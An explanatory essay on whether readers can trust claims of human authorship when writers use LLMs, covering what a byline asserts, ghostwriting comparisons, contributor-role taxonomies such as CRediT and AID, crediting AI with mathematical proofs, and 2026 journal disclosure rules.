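# Can readers trust claims of human authorship in AI-assisted writing?

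## What a claim of human authorship asserts

A claim of human authorship is a statement that a particular person wrote a text. Usually it is just a name at the top or bottom. The philosopher Räz (2024), in *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks*, notes that people assume whoever signed a text wrote it, and look further only when evidence conflicts with the signature. If he published one of Alice Munro's stories of rural Canada as his own, for example, anyone who knew him would object that he has never been there and cannot write like that.

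Large language models (LLMs) put this default under strain. An LLM is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes or rewrites text on request; ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that over a billion people use LLMs, most often for help with writing. Some of what they publish is AI-assisted, meaning that an LLM suggested, rewrote or drafted part of it. Some is AI-generated, meaning that all or almost all of the wording comes from an LLM. People can sign both kinds of text in the same way, so whether a reader can still rely on the name depends on what a person claims by signing.

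### How much the LLM does

The lightest use of an LLM is correcting the grammar of a finished draft. A heavier use is rewriting the draft so that it reads better, which keeps the writer's argument but lets the model choose much of the phrasing. Drafting from bullet points is heavier still, because the writer supplies the claims and the LLM supplies the sentences, the transitions and often some extra reasons. In the heaviest use, the writer types one line, such as a request for 700 words against driverless taxis, and the LLM produces everything else.

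The model does much the same thing in all four cases. As Räz describes it, the model takes in a prompt (the request plus any text the writer pasted in), computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment, draws one, and repeats until it reaches a stopping point. A "corrected" draft is therefore newly generated text. It usually resembles the old draft closely because the old draft is in the prompt, but a close resemblance isn't guaranteed.

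Abdulhai and colleagues give an example of a grammar-only edit changing a writer's argument. They took opinion essays on self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, and had three LLMs edit them under instructions ranging from grammar fixes to full expansion. One student had argued that since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", perhaps America was not ready for the cars. Claude Haiku, told to fix only the grammar, returned a version in which "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. It removed the "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, which now counts against the conclusion. This is a hand-picked case, and the models also saw an expert's comments on each draft, which may have prompted changes of substance. Still, it shows that a writer who asks only for grammar fixes has to reread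 the result.

Writers don't notice a boundary as they move from having AI correct their text to having it write for them. In *Delegating Before Learning*, Ren and Cho (2026) interviewed students about the messages they write at university and found five roles for AI: corrector, polisher, composer, advisor and deliberator. Somewhere between corrector and deliberator, the student stops writing text for AI to review and starts reviewing text AI wrote. When AI acts as deliberator, a prompt can be as short as "ask my professor for an extension", so the AI also decides what to ask for and how to justify it. Students then checked whether the message looked like AI and whether it sounded like them. Some sent it unchanged, others cut a sentence or filled in names, and nobody reworked a whole message. These findings come from a preliminary analysis of six interviews, so they offer little evidence of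 how common these practices are.

The share of words an AI wrote doesn't fully measure a person's contribution to a text. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing in online peer support for mental health, participants who first wrote down what they wanted to say and then had the AI strengthen it often called the work collaborative. When the AI had written most of the reply first, two participants described their part as proofreading or cleaning up. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) summarises a scheme by Wan and colleagues that sorts AI use by who plans the text and who executes it. In one of its four categories, the AI plans the text and the person writes it out, so the argument may not be the person's even though they wrote every word.

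### Four assertions in a byline

A person who signs a text ordinarily implies that she chose the words, believes what they say, will answer for them, and deserves the credit. In most writing before LLMs, these four claims went together, so people had little reason to separate them. But some can be true without the others, and each matters to readers for a different reason.

Choosing the words is the most literal sense of authorship and the hardest to define. Räz points out that Dostoevsky is the author of the novels he dictated, while someone who copies out the Bible is not its author. Räz defines the author as whatever entity produced the relevant aspects of a text without merely reproducing them. Which aspects are relevant depends on the kind of text and its context, so phrasing is surely relevant in a sonnet but may hardly be in a technical specification.

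Where phrasing does matter, readers use it as evidence of the writer's thinking. Justis Mills (2026), an editor, argues in *Don't Let LLMs Write for You* that clear prose used to indicate clear thought, because people who try to write about something they don't understand produce a mess. An LLM, however, will write clear prose around a vague idea. Mills says he was tempted to use an abstract that Claude had written for an academic paper. When he rewrote it from scratch, he noticed that Claude's version included unnecessary details and stressed minor ones, which he had missed when skimming it.

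A person can read and approve every line of a text without believing what it says. *In Defense of Writing With an LLM* describes a process in which the human steers the model and keeps passages because they are interesting and coherent, whether or not they match beliefs the human already held. Its author calls this curation and thinks writers should openly admit to it. Readers can enjoy the result if they know how it was written, but otherwise they will assume the signatory believes every argument.

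Answerability is different because it is a commitment about the future, not a fact about how the text was written. Räz mentions President Biden's executive order on AI, which Biden very likely did not write but put into force with his signature. Someone can take full responsibility for words she did not help write. She can also sign and then decline the responsibility, which worried one commenter on *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, a rule of an online forum that often discusses AI. The commenter cared less about a text from the start if its writer might later say that the LLM wrote up some half-formed ideas and nobody should hold her to them.

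Finally, there is credit, which employers, teachers and prize juries give to writers. Researchers already measure it in parts. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) asked writers separately whether they felt like the author, whether they were accountable, and how much they and the AI had each contributed to the core ideas, the structure and the wording. Answers about the writer's own contribution tended to rise and fall together (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.849, where 1 would mean perfect agreement among the items). Writers who credited themselves with the ideas mostly credited themselves with the phrasing too, so their own sense of authorship may be less fine-grained than the distinctions drawn here.

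### One article, written four ways

For example, a bus driver might want her local paper to print an opinion article against licensing driverless taxis. She could produce it in any of the four ways, and her byline would look the same.

| How she produced it | Chose the words | Believes the content | Will answer for it | Deserves the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote it; LLM fixed the grammar | Yes, almost all | Yes, once she has reread it | Yes | Yes |
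| Wrote a draft; LLM rewrote it | In part | Mostly; claims may have shifted | Yes, if she compared the versions | For the argument, less for the prose |
| Gave bullet points; LLM drafted | No | Her points, yes; the added reasons, perhaps | Readily only for her own points | For the ideas she supplied |
| Typed one line; LLM did the rest | No | The conclusion, perhaps | In name | For little beyond the topic and the decision to publish |

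The belief column needs the most care. Suppose one of her bullet points is that the taxis brake without warning in front of her bus. The LLM turns it into a good sentence and adds a concession that driverless cars could help disabled passengers. She finds the concession fair and leaves it in. She may now believe it, even if she first read it a minute ago. But a reader will suppose that she weighed the interests of disabled passengers before coming out against the taxis, and she did not. Experiments on AI-assisted writing have found that writers are not reliable judges of how far they endorse such additions.

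She can be willing to answer for the piece under all four methods, because she can always write to the editor and stand by it. Her ability to answer depends more on the method. If a reader asks where a figure came from, or whether the concession means she would accept taxis reserved for disabled people, she can answer from what she knows in the grammar case, but in the one-line case she has to find out, much as the reader would.

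Writers seem to sense when a text isn't fully their own, but sign it anyway. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people posted four postcards from an imagined trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of an AI-written one, chose one from three that the AI had written, and received the last without any input. Asked to whom the text should belong, participants leaned towards the AI for all three AI-written cards. Editing or choosing a card did not change their answers significantly compared with just receiving one. Yet for each of those cards, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the author field. This gap between what people felt and what they declared is more useful than the exact figures, which are weak evidence about today's newspapers because a pretend postcard has low stakes and the study dates from July 2022, before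 ChatGPT.

### Whether LLM text can be testimony

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, 2025) makes the fullest case that this matters. Testimony here means a person's assertion, offered to others as a reason to believe something because that person vouches for it. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. Readers care about the thinking that produced a text, and care about it even more than about the words. Two identical texts can deserve different responses if different processes produced them.
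2. A public assertion puts some of the speaker's reputation at stake. Others keep track of who turns out to be right, ask follow-up questions, cross-examine, and trace claims back to their origin.
3. LLM text, as of 2025, has no such thinking behind it. Nobody is investigating the matter over time, and there is nobody to question.
4. LLM text therefore cannot do the job that human writing does in communication.
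5. So people should not share it as though someone had written it, and readers are unwise to read it that way.

The tracing in step 2 is easy to underrate. In Benson-Tilsen's example, David thinks the group should ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both heard this from Eve, David is counting one witness as two. An LLM's summary of what people generally say hides who heard what from whom, so unsourced claims begin to pass for consensus. LessWrong now has a rule on AI-written posts based on this argument.

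Some readers objected that a lot of text doesn't need anyone to vouch for it. One commenter imagined two posts, one giving a long number that refutes a famous conjecture in arithmetic and the other a set of first-person accounts of abuses collected from Vietnam veterans. If an LLM had produced both, the number would be just as valuable, because anyone can check it, but the accounts would be worthless. Other examples of text that needs no vouching were computer-checked proofs and forecasts from a system with a good record. Benson-Tilsen largely agreed about such cases, but thought they left out most of what people tell each other: personal experiences, judgements formed by watching something for years, and hard-to-verify claims that someone backs with their reputation. That seems right, and it means his argument applies more strongly to some parts of an article than to others. Readers can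 check the bus driver's remarks on braking distances against the evidence, but they must take her word for what she has seen from the driver's seat.

Another complaint was that the essay treats LLM use as all-or-nothing, when it is a matter of degree and most serious users fall somewhere in the middle. The Abdulhai study supports this. Of 55 people free to use an LLM for an essay, 12 refused to let it generate their text, 16 had it write only a minor part, and 27 used it extensively. Benson-Tilsen had already granted that his objection weakens the more a writer changes the text. In the discussion he added that it also weakens if a writer checks LLM output so closely that she would have changed any of a hundred points had it been wrong, but leaves it alone because it is right. This is a substantial concession, because it makes the writer's scrutiny count as well as the origin of the words.

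He added that anyone who really checked LLM text would end up changing a lot because it is bad, and that anyone who had investigated a subject thoroughly could write something better unaided. Those claims apply to the models of 2025 and to writers with a gift for prose. Commenting under Mills's essay, a scientist pointed out that most authors of scientific papers are not native English speakers, and that LLMs spare them from begging colleagues to fix their English. These scientists can know a subject thoroughly without being able to write it up well in English.

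Part of Benson-Tilsen's position does not depend on quality. An LLM can write a plausible story that happens to be true of some of the people who post it, and he wants to know which of them would have told it if the LLM hadn't offered it. Another commenter saw no difference between composing a sonnet and picking the same sonnet out of thousands. That may be true of sonnets, but picking an opinion from a menu shows that the writer does not object to it, not that it was on her mind, as raising it unprompted would.

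Step 3 drew the strongest objections, from people who think LLMs have something like mental states. Benson-Tilsen accepted that LLMs may have the states needed for grammar and facts, but denied that they have the deeper processes that generate new concepts. Philosophers of testimony mostly reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Freiman's *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024) identifies three assumptions behind their view: a testifier must intend to testify, must be open to judgement as rational and responsible, and must be someone a hearer can trust, not merely rely on. Elizabeth Fricker, whom Freiman discusses, calls recorded railway announcements "fake testimony", although a passenger can learn from them when the train leaves. Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for output that reaches the hearer with no other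 human directly involved. A signed article does not fit this category, because a human has put her name to it.

The signature also makes a weaker argument sufficient. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay observed that even if LLMs turn out to have minds, their text "is not your testimony, regardless". Readers of a signed article form beliefs about its subject and also about its author, such as what she thinks, how sure she is, and which reasons persuaded her. If something else chose the reasons and set the degree of confidence, the beliefs about the author may be false even when every sentence about taxis is true. Freiman quotes a definition from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, on which a speaker testifies if she intends to convey some information, or if others reasonably take her act of communication as conveying it. By that standard, the bus driver who signs an LLM's article testifies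 to all of it, including the parts she never considered, and some of that testimony is unreliable about her.

### Ghostwriting and plagiarism

If the problem is that someone else supplied the words, it is much older than LLMs. Politicians and celebrities have long published ghostwritten work under their own names. The commenter who found it bad manners to pass off LLM text as one's own thought nearly the same applied to hiring a ghostwriter, and that this hadn't been a problem only because ghostwriters cost so much more. Writers seem to treat the two similarly. In a second experiment, Draxler and colleagues gave 96 people postcard texts that supposedly came either from an AI or from a human ghostwriter called Sasha. Participants gave similar justifications for signing in both cases, though they were more willing to say that the text belonged to Sasha than to the AI, and the gap between whose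 text they felt it was and whose name they put on it was wider for Sasha.

Plagiarism is a worse comparison than ghostwriting. A plagiarist misleads the reader and also wrongs the original writer by taking their words without consent. A ghostwriter has consented, usually for money, and no one has yet established that an LLM has a claim to credit (the claims of the people whose writing trained it are a separate dispute). With both ghostwriters and LLMs, the remaining concern is the effect on the reader, which depends on what the reader expects. This is why Räz thinks someone who signs a text may lose some of the standing it brought them if their undisclosed ghostwriter is discovered, while hardly anyone minds about celebrity memoirs, where people assume substantial help.

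Expectations about AI could loosen in the same way. If readers came to assume that an LLM had worded most opinion articles, a byline would no longer mislead them about who chose the words. But they would probably still expect the named person to believe the claims and answer for them. People who accept a ghostwritten memoir would still feel cheated if the celebrity didn't remember the events in it or refused to discuss them.

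## Contributor-role taxonomies and what they record about AI

Long before LLMs existed, scientific journals had to separate the different claims implied by a byline, because a research paper may have dozens of authors and they cannot all have written it. Editors drew up rules about who counts as an author, and publishers began printing statements of what each contributor did. Both the rules and the statements assume that contributors are people, so neither has an obvious place for an LLM that drafts a paper or writes its statistics code.

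### Why an AI cannot be an author

The best-known rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, a person is an author only if she meets all four of these criteria:

1. She contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. She drafted the work or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
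3. She gave final approval to the published version.
4. She agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

An LLM can analyse data, draft a paper and criticise a draft, so it can do much of the work that the criteria describe, but it cannot make a commitment. ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. If a reader finds an impossible blood pressure in a table two years after publication, the editor needs someone who will go back to the records. By then the LLM's maker may have withdrawn the model. Better models don't weaken this reason, because it doesn't depend on how well an LLM writes. They could more easily weaken Benson-Tilsen's claim that no real thinking lies behind LLM text, since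 he made it about the models of 2025.

A scientist can meet ICMJE's drafting criterion by either drafting the paper or reviewing it critically, so an author need not have written any of it. Readers therefore can't infer from a medical paper's byline that a particular author chose the words, which makes it a weaker claim than a newspaper byline. Even when an LLM writes the whole draft, the people who designed the study can meet all four criteria, provided they really review the text. Editing the language or helping with the writing is not enough to make someone an author. ICMJE puts people who did only that in the acknowledgements, and it asks authors to report an LLM's help with the writing there too.

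### What CRediT records

For statements of who did what, the standard form is CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy. It grew out of a workshop that the Wellcome Trust and Harvard University hosted in 2012, as the librarian Kari Weaver (2024) recounts in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework*, and it came into general use in 2015. In January 2022 the American National Standards Institute approved it as ANSI/NISO Z39.104-2022. NISO's *CRediT, Contributor Roles Taxonomy* (2022) defines 14 roles:

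- Planning and managing: conceptualization, methodology, supervision, project administration, funding acquisition
- Doing the research: investigation, resources, data curation, software, formal analysis, validation
- Presenting it: visualization, writing – original draft, writing – review & editing

(The grouping is only for convenience; the standard lists the roles alphabetically.) One person can hold several roles, and several people can share one.

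Uptake is large but uneven. Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)*, report that 22.5% of the research articles, preprints and conference papers from 2024 with full text in the Dimensions database used CRediT. The publisher PLOS requires it in all its journals. Many others collect the roles only as a sentence at the end of the manuscript, so databases cannot easily read or count them. Crossref, which keeps the central records for scholarly articles, announced in July 2024 that it planned to include the roles.

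Hosseini and colleagues, several of whom helped to create or maintain CRediT, stress that it describes what authors and other contributors did and is "NOT intended to define what constitutes authorship". Someone can hold the funding acquisition role, for example, and still fail ICMJE's test, because raising money alone does not qualify someone as an author.

### Who wrote the original draft?

Under NISO's definition, a person holds the "Writing – original draft" role if she prepared, created or presented the work, and in particular if she wrote its first draft. Substantial translation counts too. Hosseini and colleagues add example tasks, such as creating the first full version of an article.

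Suppose a researcher pastes her notes into an LLM and it returns a complete draft. She can claim CRediT's original-draft role without lying, because she prepared the draft in the sense that it exists because of her notes and her request, and no other person worked on it. A stricter reader might object that writing means composing sentences. The role's definition supports that objection by mentioning translation, since a translator supplies the words and not the ideas. But on the strict reading nobody could claim the role, because CRediT assigns roles only to people. Most researchers will surely enter their own name rather than leave the role empty.

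The software role is even looser, because NISO's definition includes testing existing code. A person who tested a program written by an LLM clearly qualifies. The example tasks for all 14 roles mention AI only once, in a formal analysis task where a researcher applies AI models to predict outcomes. AI is a research method in that example, and the paper itself would describe it.

The committee in charge of CRediT has kept the original roles, although it knows that research has changed since 2015, partly because of AI. Hosseini and colleagues explain that researchers have proposed so many different changes that no single list could accommodate them all. They also think that extra roles or frequent updates would make CRediT harder to use across disciplines, and they do not currently have the money or staff for a revision.

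### Schemes for recording the AI's part

GAIDeT, the Generative Artificial Intelligence Delegation Taxonomy, is one of the separate schemes built for AI. It is based on the idea that researchers delegate tasks to an AI much as they might to an assistant. Its developers complained that disclosures were often missing or as vague as "We used ChatGPT to improve clarity", in a post that the librarian Price (2025) excerpted in *GAIDeT*. They offer a checklist on which authors state which tasks they delegated, at which stage of the research, how they used the output, and which version of the tool they had. A standard sentence then places all responsibility for the manuscript on the authors.

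Weaver's AID Framework borrows its form from CRediT. An AID statement goes at the end of a paper and begins with the tool, its version and the dates of use. It then lists only the headings for tasks in which the authors used AI, each with a short description in their own words. The 14 headings include conceptualization, information collection, data analysis, interpretation and visualization. Colons and semicolons have fixed positions so that a computer can also read the statement.

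AID has a heading for reviewing and editing a manuscript with AI and another for translating it, but none for drafting it. The University of Waterloo's *ChatGPT and Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a library guide to the framework, explains that Weaver edited the categories that overlap with CRediT to reflect that an AI cannot be an author. This is a likely reason for the missing heading. If so, a rule about who can take responsibility for a text has affected what the framework records about how the text was made, since an AI can produce a first draft whether or not anyone calls it an author.

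Weaver has since helped to write a scheme without this gap. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) proposes 18 categories of research task for which authors might report AI use. "Drafting manuscript or abstract text" is one, separate from translation and from editing or rewriting, and generating computer code is another. The list leaves out project management and fundraising because AI use there is unlikely to affect what a paper reports. The scheme is still a draft, which the group put out for a second round of consultation from July to October 2026. Authors still have no common standard, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) attributes confusion among authors, reviewers and editors to the lack of one.

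There is some evidence that authors disclose more in a fixed form than in a blank box. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) compares several schemes and singles out DAISY, a form for writing disclosures. In DAISY's evaluation, disclosures became more complete, and authors did not necessarily feel less comfortable disclosing.

### One paper, three records

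Suppose a nurse and a statistician study whether text-message reminders reduce missed appointments at a clinic. The nurse has the idea, collects the appointment records and has ChatGPT draft the paper from two pages of notes. The statistician has ChatGPT write the code that compares patients who got reminders with those who didn't, then runs the code and checks the main result by hand. Both correct and approve the draft, and both meet ICMJE's criteria for authorship.

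| Scheme | What they would write | What a reader learns | What a reader cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRediT | Nurse: conceptualization, investigation, writing – original draft. Statistician: formal analysis, software, validation, writing – review & editing | Whom to ask about the records and whom to ask about the analysis | That an LLM was involved |
| GAIDeT | Delegated to ChatGPT (with version): drafting the text at the writing stage, coding at the analysis stage. The authors corrected the draft and tested the code. Responsibility lies with the authors | That ChatGPT produced the first draft and the code, and what the authors did with them | Which author delegated which task |
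| AID | Artificial Intelligence Tool: ChatGPT (with version and dates); Data Analysis: ChatGPT wrote the code for comparing the two groups; Writing—Review & Editing: ChatGPT drafted the paper from an author's notes. | Much the same as from GAIDeT, if she reads the descriptions | From the headings alone, that ChatGPT did more than edit |

Every entry in the CRediT row is true, but together they would lead a reader who knows nothing about the LLM to think that the nurse wrote the paper and the statistician programmed the analysis. Under AID, the authors can describe the LLM's work openly, but they have to put the description under a heading about editing. Weaver designed the statements for machines as well as people, and a program that counts headings across thousands of papers would record this one as AI-edited. CRediT and GAIDeT together give the best record, because a reader can work out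 from them that the nurse handed the drafting to the LLM and the statistician handed it the coding.

A reader still wouldn't know how well the authors checked the AI's work. Weaver and colleagues suggest that authors might describe their checks. Their examples range from a bare statement that the authors reviewed all AI-generated content to an account of one author rerunning every analysis with established scripts and comparing the results with the raw data. The bare statement is nearly useless because any author would sign it, but the detailed account gives a reader something to test and someone to ask. Some researchers consulted on the standard find this much documentation excessive, and they may be right for a paper with a dozen small uses of AI.

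AID tells authors who used no AI to leave the statement out, so readers can't tell whether a paper without one involved no AI or its authors didn't disclose their use. Weaver and colleagues add that the authors may have judged their use too minor to mention, or may never have considered the question. Many people they consulted wanted every paper to include an explicit statement, even if only to say that there was nothing to report, as many journals already require for conflicts of interest.

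### How much of the work

A list of tasks doesn't show how much of each task a person did. ICMJE concedes that contribution statements don't settle how much a person must contribute, or how well, to count as an author. CRediT lets journals mark a person's part in a role as lead, equal or supporting, but these labels compare people only with other people, so someone can be listed as lead writer of the original draft whether ChatGPT wrote none of it or all of it.

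There is a good argument for also recording the extent of each contribution in contribution statements, especially as the statements become data. Hosseini and colleagues would like to connect the roles to ORCID, a system of identifiers for researchers, so that institutions could tally what each person has done over a career. If the statements recorded only roles, a tally of original drafts would count a researcher who wrote thirty papers the same as one who prompted an AI to write thirty.

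AI use is hard to measure. Weaver and colleagues considered a numerical threshold for it and rejected the idea because there is no clear way to calculate what proportion of a paper's results an AI influenced. Word counts would hardly help, since they track a person's contribution poorly. Hosseini and colleagues' worry about usability also applies, since even the present roles are hard to assign consistently on papers with hundreds of authors.

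Coarse grades avoid false precision. In *Stop asking writers if they used AI. Just ask them how much* (2026), Brewster, who runs a publishing platform for journalists, proposes in the magazine *Fortune* that writers print one of six levels beside their byline. An open-source AI Usage Scale has six very similar levels, and at least one small publisher, The Datatech Times, already prints an AI level by each byline. The bus driver's four ways of producing her article fit on Brewster's scale quite neatly:

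| Level | What the AI did | Her article |
|---|---|---|
| H5 Human | Nothing, apart from spellchecking | |
| H4 Assisted | Helped with research, fact-checking, headlines or grammar, but rewrote no sentence | LLM fixed the grammar |
| H3 Polished | Rewrote parts of the author's full draft | LLM rewrote her draft |
| H2 Co-written | Traded passages with the author, who supplied the argument and did a real edit | |
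| H1 Ghostwritten | Wrote the first full draft from the author's notes or reporting | LLM drafted from her bullet points |
| H0 A.I. Slop | Wrote it from a prompt alone, with light edits at most | She typed one line |

These levels are more useful to a newspaper reader than a list of research tasks, and she can understand them at a glance. But they measure the AI's share of the words better than its share of the thinking. If an LLM supplied the whole argument and a writer then wrote every sentence herself, her article would get an H4, the second most human grade, because the AI had helped with everything but the writing. Writers can also cross the line between H4 and H3 without noticing. Someone who asks only for grammar fixes might choose H4 in good faith, unaware that the LLM has rewritten a sentence.

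Hardly anyone will describe their own article as slop, so writers who belong at H0, the bottom label, will call their articles ghostwritten. Brewster argues that a label protects writers because there is nothing left to expose once they have disclosed how they worked, but this holds only if readers believe the label. His main example is the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, who said that AI had not written all of his *Wall Street Journal* article. Pangram, a program that estimates from wording alone whether an LLM wrote a text, scored the article as entirely AI. Druckenmiller might claim an H2, while a reader who trusted Pangram would suspect an H1 or an H0.

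### Crediting an AI with a proof

In mathematics, AI systems now do work that would make a person an author. OpenAI's paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, names "OpenAI" as the only author. *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recounts that a blogger credited the researchers who prompted the AI and checked the proof. Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that the achievement belonged to the whole company and that nobody should single out the people involved at the final stage.

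Bubeck has a point, since many people build a model before anyone can prompt it. But a company's name doesn't tell readers whom to question. ICMJE allows a group to sign a paper if it clearly identifies the members who can take credit and responsibility. Its rules apply to medical journals, not AI companies, but it would be reasonable to ask the same of a company credited for its model's work.

*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis under his own name in November 2026, as something he had done working with Claude, the company's model. In February 2026, four physicists had tried to credit the AI itself by publishing a paper with Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, as co-author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2 (Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, *What does generative AI mean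 for science?*). Weil's name stands in for the AI's, but it does not show what he himself contributed to the physics.

Many mathematicians want credit to stay with people. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June 2026 with the International Mathematical Union's endorsement, holds that results belong to specific authors who take credit for the discovery and responsibility for its correctness. Thousands have signed it, according to Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* Others declined because they think an AI that generates a valid proof can sometimes deserve authorship. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* replies that the declaration's commitment to "the humanity of authorship" is a political position and was never meant to follow from an abstract concept of an author.

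That seems the right way to defend it, because the usual reason for excluding an AI is weaker in mathematics than in medicine. Alpöge published the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. No person could vouch for every line, and none needs to. Someone must still confirm that the code states the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it, and the Leiden text warns that errors can go unnoticed in this translation. Someone must also credit the earlier human work that the proof draws on, which models often fail to cite. A person could do both without having discovered anything, so readers will often be wrong to assume that whoever takes responsibility for a theorem also found it.

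Most mathematicians who use AI acknowledge it in a note rather than list it as an author. According to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Under ICMJE's rules, a human colleague who contributed that much would be entitled to the chance to become an author.

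## What journals require authors to disclose

CRediT gives authors nowhere to record an LLM's work, so publishers have written separate rules on reporting it. In October 2026 Manusights, a company that sells services to authors, read 49 of these policies, which cover 100 journals. *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (Manusights, 2026) reports that 44 require authors to disclose AI use, three ask only about AI used in the research itself, and one requires no disclosure. None allows authors to list an AI as a co-author. Publishers agree much less about which uses are worth reporting, and they differ most over help with language.

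### The rules in 2026

ICMJE, whose authorship criteria exclude chatbots, has the simplest rule. In January 2026 it added a section on AI to its recommendations for medical journals (ICMJE, 2026). Under *Use of AI by Authors*, anyone who used an LLM, a chatbot or an image generator in producing a paper should describe how in both the cover letter and the paper. Authors should also name the tool and its purpose. ICMJE makes no exception for copy-editing.

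The big publishers have their own versions, most of them recent. Elsevier updated its *Generative AI policies for journals* in June 2026, and Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, released the AI section of the *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) in August. The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, also revised its rules that month, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). The details of JAMA's rules below come from RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), whose writer discloses using AI to research and organise the page. The details of the *Science* journals' rules come from Manusights.

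| Rules | Authors must declare | Authors need not declare | Where the statement goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Any AI use in producing the submitted work | No exemptions | Cover letter, plus acknowledgments for writing or methods for research |
| Springer Nature | Generative AI use, including AI-assisted copy-editing | Light polishing, on one reading | An "AI Use Declaration" at the end, plus methods for research |
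| *Science* | AI used in the research, or as an aid in writing or presenting the paper | Editing for clarity, literature searches, help with gathering references, formatting of data or code | Cover letter, plus methods or acknowledgments |
| Elsevier | AI used to prepare the manuscript, including substantive changes to sentence structure or organisation | Basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation; assistive technology for disabled authors | A separate declaration just before the references, plus methods for research |
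| JAMA | AI used for manuscript preparation, translation, literature searches, research or graphics | Grammar and spelling checks | Acknowledgments, plus methods or figure legends for research |

The publishers also want different amounts of detail. JAMA asks for the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, and how and where the authors used it. Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* asks for a similar list plus the prompts. Elsevier's printed disclosure covers only the tool, its purpose and the extent of the authors' oversight, but Elsevier advises authors to keep logs, prompts and tracked changes in case an editor asks for them. Avi Staiman, who runs an editing company for researchers, writes in The Scholarly Kitchen that the computing society ACM calls for every AI chat related to the research.

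Springer Nature now says authors should declare AI-assisted copy-editing, which an earlier version of its rules, *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, did not require. The August framework, however, sorts AI uses into green, amber and red by risk, and puts "using an LLM to polish or refine the language" in green, where the only remark about disclosure is that it "enhances trust and transparency". Extensive copy-editing is amber, where disclosure is a condition of using AI. An author who reads only the framework could reasonably conclude that declaring light polishing is optional. Manusights, advising people who submit to one of the *Nature* journals, calls the guidance on copy-editing inconsistent and recommends declaring it.

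Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Two of the largest are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). For its 2026 meeting, ICLR required authors to disclose any LLM use. For 2027, it asks for a section on AI use in each paper, which doesn't count towards the page limit, and for some of the same information on the submission form. It also lists common research tasks, with guidance on which ones authors need to disclose. In 2025, NeurIPS did not require authors to declare LLM use if it was only for writing, editing or formatting, but invited them to report it in a survey for its own statistics.

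Some editors restrict the use of AI in writing that readers value for its author's judgement. JAMA no longer lets authors draft opinion articles, letters to the editor or online comments with AI. According to RheumNow, editors had noticed a surge of opinion pieces and letters, often from people without expertise in the topic. NeurIPS (2026) required position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments, to be substantially human-written, and limited AI to copy-editing and similar peripheral changes. It did so partly because the chairs worried that AI-generated text can differ greatly from what its authors meant.

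### Three paragraphs, "improved"

Suppose a cardiologist pastes three paragraphs from the discussion section of her paper into ChatGPT and types "improve this". ChatGPT returns shorter sentences and moves one from the end of a paragraph to the beginning. She reads the new version and keeps it.

A researcher who asks ChatGPT to make her manuscript clearer has to report this in her cover letter and acknowledgments if she submits to a journal that follows ICMJE. At a Springer Nature journal, she should now report it in her AI Use Declaration, although the older rules would probably have excused her. *Science* exempts editing that improves the clarity of language, which would let her leave it undisclosed, but it also wants authors to report AI that they used as an aid in writing, and both rules apply to her request. If ChatGPT had also changed "may reduce" to "reduces", she could hardly call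 that an edit for clarity, because it makes the finding sound more certain.

Elsevier's disclosure rule depends on what ChatGPT did to the cardiologist's text, whatever she asked it to do. She would have nothing to declare if it had only moved two commas, but it restructured sentences, so she must disclose its use. Zhang (2026), writing for Elsevier in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, explains that readers should be able to see where AI played a meaningful role. That is a sensible aim, but the cardiologist must compare her draft with ChatGPT's version to know whether the rule applies to her.

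JAMA exempts grammar and spelling checks from disclosure, but her request went beyond those, so she should probably report it as manuscript preparation. If the three paragraphs were a letter to the editor, the rules wouldn't clearly cover her request, because AI may fix a letter's spelling but not draft it, and improving a draft is neither.

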